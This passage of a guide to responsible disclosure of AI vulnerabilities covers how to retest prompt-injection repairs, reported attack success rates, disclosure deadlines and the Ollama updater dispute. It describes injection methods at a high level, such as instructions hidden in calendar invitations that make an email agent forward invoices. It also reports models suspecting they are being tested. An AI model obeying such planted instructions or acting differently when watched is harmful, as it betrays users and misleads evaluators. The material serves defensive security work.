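| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

(The Wilson interval for no successes in 20 tries goes up to 16%. It is a little higher because it allows for error in both directions.)

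If the attack's true success rate were at the upper limit, an attacker who made as many tries as the researcher would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So 300 tries without a success are not very reassuring if an attacker can easily send 300 emails.

The same calculation helps readers evaluate published claims. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5's browser agent succeeded across 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent try, the true attack success rate could still be about 2.3%. That would be a very good result, but it would not mean prompt injection had been solved.

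Even this limit is optimistic, because it applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and a real attacker who fails will try something else. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and then with conversations in which the attacker could keep adjusting. The attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4, and from 3.6% to 16.2% against Claude Opus 4.6. Three Amazon models did better in the longer conversations, so the effect isn't universal, but nobody could have predicted the conversation results from the single-message results.

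The setting of a retest matters just as much. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards on, 57.1% had still succeeded by that point. A researcher who retested only in the coding environment would have wrongly concluded that the model resisted the attack everywhere.

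Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. An obviously artificial retest might therefore make a repair look better than it is, so test emails should look like the ones the agent normally receives.

### The researcher's part in the repair

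A researcher who reports a flaw should offer to retest the repair, since she knows the attack better than anyone at the vendor. She may need new permission first, because the original agreement may have ended or the new version may run only on the live service. She should begin by repeating the exact attack she reported as many times as she can, and move on to subtler tests only if it no longer works.

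Then she should try variants of the attack. For the email agent, she could reword the instruction, translate it, or move it from the message to an attachment or a calendar invitation. If she sends the vendor every variant before the retest, its engineers may train the model on those examples, and the retest will show only that the model has learned them. She can tell the vendor she is keeping a few for the retest and share them as soon as it is finished. She should also test the agent on ordinary tasks. If it now refuses to forward any invoice, it has lost a useful function, and its users may switch the protection off.

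Users may need help before the repair is ready. The researcher can suggest temporary measures that she has tested, and the vendor is usually best placed to pass them on. OpenAI advised Atlas users to stay logged out of websites when the task allows it, check confirmation requests carefully, and give the agent specific tasks rather than, for example, asking it to review all their email and "take whatever action is needed". Such advice is worth giving, but it leaves users responsible for a flaw they didn't create, and many will never read it. If the danger is serious, the researcher should ask the vendor to change the default setting or turn the feature off temporarily.

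Finally, she should say what remains unfixed. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully ‘solved’", so a researcher has no reason to certify that one vendor has solved it. Suppose her original attack fails in all 300 runs, but a version hidden in a calendar invitation works in 2 runs out of 100. She should give the vendor both results, with dates and version numbers, and describe the flaw as partly repaired. If the vendor wants to announce a complete fix and say she confirmed it, she should ask it to correct the announcement or leave her name out.

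## What should be published, and when?

Once a vendor has fixed a flaw, or has failed to, the researcher has to decide whether to tell the public, when to do it, and how much detail to give. These are separate decisions, though people often argue about them as if they were one. For example, she can warn users today and keep her exploit code private for another month, or for good.

In July 2025, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, began a trial of publishing information about each vulnerability in two stages. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, the team would name the vendor and product and give the disclosure deadline. According to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*, it would withhold technical details and exploit code until that deadline. The developers of an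 inference server could then learn early that a library they use will soon need an update. Attackers also learn where to look, which matters more for a small library than for a huge operating system.

Anthropic reveals even less at first about the vulnerabilities its models find in other people's software. It publishes a ledger with a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the text. Nobody can practically work out the text from the hash, but when Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The ledger held 7,349 hashes in early November, according to Anthropic (2026). The date beside each hash comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so the dates are weaker evidence than the hashes.

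### Reasons to publish and reasons to wait

Server owners can't install an update or disconnect a feature to protect against a flaw they have never heard of. Publication also puts pressure on vendors. In January 2020, Security Magazine quoted Project Zero as saying that vendors fixed 97.7% of the flaws it reported within its 90-day deadline. That suggests deadlines work, though nobody knows how many of those vendors would have been as quick without one.

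Other researchers also need details to check a result. If a company announces that an attack on its model worked half the time and has since stopped working, outsiders can't test either claim without knowing roughly what the attack was.

The case against publishing is that attackers read the same reports, often before the people who need to install the fix. Those people had no say in the decision to publish. Publishing a vulnerability in an AI model can also endanger people who have never used it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks.

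### How soon attackers arrive

On March 17, 2026, a critical vulnerability became public in Langflow, a popular open-source framework for building AI agents. It let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that decoy servers run by the security company Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaw within 20 hours. An attacker first stole sensitive data from a decoy shortly before the 25-hour mark. March 17 was a Tuesday, so an owner who waited until the weekend to update would have been several days late. The decoys can't show how many real servers attackers broke into.

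That spring, attackers exploited two flaws in Linux, the operating system that most AI servers run on, soon after they became public. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that attackers were exploiting the first, called Copy Fail, within days of its publication. A week later, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed to a five-day embargo on the second, Dirty Frag, so that the makers of different Linux versions could prepare patches together. Others who had independently found the same class of vulnerability published it within hours. No patch was ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. Users were exposed even though Kim had followed the practice of coordinated disclosure.

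These cases show that attackers are fast, but not how much public exploit code adds to the danger, because attackers might have been nearly as fast with only a written description. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar vulnerabilities with and without public code. Even that comparison could mislead, since researchers are more likely to write exploits for the flaws that attackers would want anyway.

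The evidence is better on what happens when nobody publishes exploit code. After the developers of React, a widely used web framework, released several security patches, the security analyst Himanshu Anand compared the old source code with the new. With a language model's help, he built a working exploit in 30 minutes. According to The Decoder, this used to take experienced engineers days. Anand is an experienced analyst, so some criminals would need longer, but he started with only the patch.

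### What withholding code still achieves

This weakens the usual argument for holding back exploit code, that users need time to install the patch before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw. Project Zero now assumes users have no such time. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls this assumption "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior" and warns that waiting can create a false sense of secrecy.

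The argument is strongest for open-source software, where anyone can read the fix. It is weaker for a service that runs only on the vendor's machines, because an outsider has no old and new versions to compare. If there is no patch yet, a working exploit may save an attacker a good deal of effort. Withholding code also hinders people who can run a finished program but couldn't write one, even with a model's help, and there are presumably many more of them than there are people like Anand.

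Defenders need some details immediately. A researcher can publish the affected versions, the settings that make the attack possible, the traces it leaves in a server's logs, and a harmless way to check whether a server is vulnerable. Server owners can act on these details without an exploit. If someone else's exploit is already circulating, the researcher has less reason either to withhold her own or to publish it.

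### The 90-day convention and its replacements

For years, many researchers gave vendors about 90 days to fix a vulnerability before publishing the details. Google Project Zero popularized that deadline, and from 2021 it usually waited 30 days after a fix so that users could update. In two examples from its *90+30 policy*, details of a vulnerability fixed on day 47 came out on day 77, and details of one fixed on day 83 came out on day 113.

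On November 13, 2026, Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. It now publishes 90 days after the report whether or not the vendor has released a fix, and it will shorten that deadline in two steps. Each day the vendor takes to release a fix now leaves users one day less to install it before the details appear. Users now get 43 days in the first example, which is more than before, but only seven in the second.

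Anthropic announced its own change three days later. OpenAI sets no deadline. The three policies cover vulnerabilities that the companies find in other people's software, so they don't govern what an outside researcher may publish about Claude or ChatGPT.

| Who reports the vulnerability | Deadline for the vendor | Full details after a fix | Some exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days after the fix | Up to 14 extra days if a fix was close |
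| Project Zero now | 90 days, falling to 60 on February 2, 2027 and 30 on January 3, 2028 | At the deadline | Occasional extra time for hardware |
| Anthropic, for reports made before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days after the fix | 14 extra days if the maintainer is making progress |
| Anthropic, for reports made from January 1, 2027 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | 30 days after the fix | The same 14 days; 7-day deadline if attackers are already exploiting the flaw |
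| OpenAI | None | Usually when the vendor agrees | Can publish without consent, for example if the vendor doesn't respond |

According to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022), the Zero Day Initiative generally gave vendors 120 days before disclosing a vulnerability, but cut this to between 30 and 90 days when an earlier patch had failed. The shorter deadline seems fair, since the vendor has already had one chance to study the problem.

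OpenAI explained its choice in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). It expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which maintainers might need longer to fix properly. Google and Anthropic have since drawn the opposite conclusion from the same progress, reasoning that if their models can find a bug, so can somebody else's, which leaves the vendor less time to fix it.

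An open-ended policy is easier on a maintainer who is working hard on a difficult repair, but it puts little pressure on one who isn't. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) allows publication when a vendor "has not acted with appropriate diligence", but OpenAI decides when that is the case, so neither the maintainer nor the users can tell in advance how long the maintainer has before publication.

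Anthropic's policy is more definite but not entirely clear. Garrity complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the earlier version set two conflicting times for publication after a patch. The new version, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, has the same structure. Anthropic aims to share details when the deadline passes or a patch comes out, whichever is first, but also to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing "full technical details". The two rules are compatible if the first publication is only a summary, but Anthropic should state what that summary contains.

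Garrity, of the vulnerability intelligence company VulnCheck, also identified ten findings that were past the old 90-day deadline and still not public. Vendors will soon stop worrying about a deadline that the reporter doesn't enforce. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on overdue serious bugs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

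The two companies also disagree about whether deadlines should depend on severity. Anthropic gives vendors less time for serious flaws, while Project Zero argues that severity affects only the harm an attack does, not the chance that attackers will find the flaw. That is true, but the expected harm depends on both, and a maintainer with twenty reports needs some reason to start with one of them. Project Zero can ignore severity more easily because it files only fairly serious bugs. A weakness of Anthropic's approach is that it generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer can gain 15 days by rating a high-severity flaw as medium.

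### Whether 30 days is enough

The main argument for short deadlines is that other people are increasingly likely to find the same flaw. If the chance that someone else finds it is r per day, the chance that this happens during an embargo of t days is 1 − (1 − r)^t. At 1% per day, that is 26% over 30 days and 60% over 90 days, so the shorter embargo helps a lot. At 10% per day, the chance is already 96% over 30 days, and only a much faster fix would help.

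Nobody knows how often different people find the same flaw, and the rate must vary a great deal between products. Anand once reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. At that pace, about eight people would report the flaw during a 30-day embargo and about 24 during a 90-day embargo, not counting anyone who found it and didn't report it. He presumably chose the example because it was striking, so it may not be typical.

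AI tools could also leak embargoed flaws more directly. In May 2026, someone asked on a mailing list archived by Openwall (2026) whether maintainers who discuss these flaws with public AI services might help other users find them, because the companies may train on those conversations, and whether shorter embargoes would reduce the risk. A simpler precaution is to use a service that has agreed not to train on customers' data, or to run an open model locally.

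Michael Catanzaro, the security coordinator for the Linux desktop project GNOME, found from the project's own records that maintainers usually either fixed a vulnerability within one to three weeks or did not fix it within 90 days. Linuxiac's *GNOME Cuts Security Disclosure Deadline From 90 to 30 Days* (2026) reports that GNOME adopted a 30-day deadline on August 1. If most projects work this way, the last 60 days of a 90-day embargo protect very few users. But GNOME's experience may not apply to a chip maker or to a company whose customers have to retest a whole system before each update.

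Maintainers may have too many reports to handle. By November 2, Anthropic had sent 5,087 findings to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those findings, about 12%. This isn't a fair measure of how many will eventually be fixed, because some reports were only days old and others may be false alarms. But if a large share remain unfixed after 30 days, publishing on a strict deadline will reveal many unpatched vulnerabilities to attackers.

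Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that vendors Project Zero consulted worried that harsh deadlines would push them to fix its bugs before more severe ones from other people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* adds that some vendors might stop trying. The researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers would "burn out and give up".

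Project Zero responded by phasing in its change over more than a year. Anthropic offers suggested patches where it can, and promises not to send a project large numbers of findings without first trying to agree on a manageable pace. That promise probably helps a volunteer more than an extra month on each report would. An independent researcher with an AI tool and forty findings could also pace their reports, by sending the few most serious first and asking when the maintainers can take more.

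### The Ollama updater

Striga's dispute with Ollama shows the purpose of a disclosure deadline. Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* explains that Striga found the two flaws in Ollama's Windows updater while auditing the project's public code. Anyone else could have found them the same way. Striga reported the flaws to Ollama on January 27, 2026. The 90-day disclosure period ended on April 27, and the flaws were still unpatched when CERT Polska (2026) published its advisory two days later.

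The entry in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, records that the maintainers were told about the problem early but didn't provide details or the range of affected versions. That helps explain why CERT Polska's list of vulnerable versions stopped at 0.17.5. CERT Polska listed the versions that somebody had tested and warned that others might be vulnerable too. When a vendor doesn't respond, the public warning is likely to be late and less accurate.

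Striga was right to publish. After three months of waiting, it had little reason to expect a fix in the fourth, and once users knew about the flaws, they could turn off automatic updates and stop Ollama from starting by itself at login. An attacker also needed control over the source of a victim's updates, which few people have, so publication didn't make every Windows user an easy target.

However, a user who follows this advice and turns off automatic updates has to install every later security fix by hand, and Ollama had recently fixed its memory leak in a release that it didn't present as a security update. A warning about an unfixed flaw should therefore tell users what protection they lose by following it and how else to get that protection.

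Striga could have warned users sooner, with fewer details. But telling people not to trust the Windows updater would have given a competent attacker a strong hint about where to look. When the only protection is to turn off the faulty part, it is hard to decide when to publish separately from how much to reveal.

Under other policies, the public would have learned of the flaws earlier. Both were rated high severity, with a CVSS score of 7.7. Under Anthropic's 2027 rules, a reporter would go to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a response and aim to publish after 30, on February 26. With a vendor that was never going to answer in time, waiting another 60 days mostly gave attackers longer to find the flaws while users didn't know about them.

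### Describing an attack on a model

A flaw in an AI model is harder to publish safely than one in conventional software, because there may never be a day when everyone is protected. One developer may block a jailbreak that still works on a competitor's model, and nobody can recall an open model's weights. Publishing a working prompt is also closer to publishing a finished tool, since a reader needs no technical skill to copy it.

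Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend a middle course, in which researchers keep the full prompts and harmful outputs private but may describe the work at a high level once the developer has fixed the problem or a reasonable period has passed. A researcher who tested the partly repaired email agent, for example, could report that an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation still made the agent forward an invoice in 2 of 100 runs. She would leave out the instruction itself, give the agent's version and the date, and recommend disconnecting the calendar until the vendor has done more to fix the problem.

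Users lose almost nothing by this, because they need to know which feature is dangerous, not which words trigger the attack. Other researchers lose more, because they can't confirm the 2% or find out whether the attack works on another agent. She could offer the test files privately to researchers who have a good reason to repeat the work, and publish a hash of the files so that anyone can later check that she hasn't changed them.

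Publishing the technique but withholding the prompt works badly for some jailbreaks, because they are so simple that a reader who knows the technique can write the prompt in a minute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Describing those techniques again would reveal little, but naming the combinations that work would save an attacker the search. If a jailbreak gives real help with weapons, the researcher should probably withhold the technique too, and publish only the model, the kind of harm, the date and the developer's response.

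A delay before publication doesn't guarantee that a model's vulnerability will be fixed. The researchers who extracted training data and whole books from commercial models waited 90 days, and their methods still worked on some systems afterwards. They could reasonably publish because a memorized novel can't be used as a weapon, but researchers should retest just before publication and reconsider how much to include.

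Academic researchers must also give conference reviewers enough detail to judge the result and explain how they protected the people affected. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, has told authors in its calls for papers that notifying vendors 45 to 90 days before publication is consistent with their ethical duties. It has also required them to discuss in their submissions what they have done, or plan to do, about the vulnerabilities. Authors can submit before notifying the vendor, but review takes months, and a researcher who waits for acceptance to notify the vendor leaves users exposed for the sake of her own schedule.

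### Confidentiality agreements in bounty programs

A researcher may have signed away the right to decide what to publish and when before she finds anything. OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed programs for weapons jailbreaks have broad confidentiality agreements. OpenAI's agreement covers prompts, the model's answers, findings and all communications. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks outside the program, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent.

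The companies have a good reason for some secrecy. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge, a jailbreak that becomes public before the developer can block it may help somebody cause serious harm. Even a fixed jailbreak can be dangerous if a small variation still works. These risks justify keeping the prompts private for a long time, perhaps permanently, but the public still needs to know that the jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the company took to respond in order to judge the company's safeguards.

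The critics' most serious objection is that the agreements don't clearly let a researcher warn other affected developers, whose users may remain at risk because she reported the problem to a different company first. An embargo on a software flaw normally lets everyone who has to write a patch learn about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the agreements to exempt reports to governments and other affected developers.

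Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for a process in which developers disclose significant risks and remedies to each other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. The developer that first hears of a jailbreak could pass it on through the forum, but the researcher would have to trust the developer to do so, and outsiders can't see how often members use the agreement.

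Anthropic has loosened such terms before. Project Glasswing gives selected organizations access to Claude Mythos to find vulnerabilities, and these partners originally worked under confidentiality agreements. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that the partners had asked for the agreements, and that Anthropic changed them so that important findings could reach more defenders. Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks already lets researchers share their findings with other affected developers. The weapons program could allow this sharing too, without letting anyone publish a dangerous prompt.

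Researchers can also report a jailbreak to Anthropic without joining a bounty program. Anthropic's general disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of its models, but the company welcomes jailbreak reports at a separate user-safety address if they include enough detail to reproduce the problem. This partly addresses the complaint that outsiders have nowhere to report what they find. A researcher who suspects that her finding affects several companies may do better to report it this way and give up the payment, because she would then be free to warn the others.
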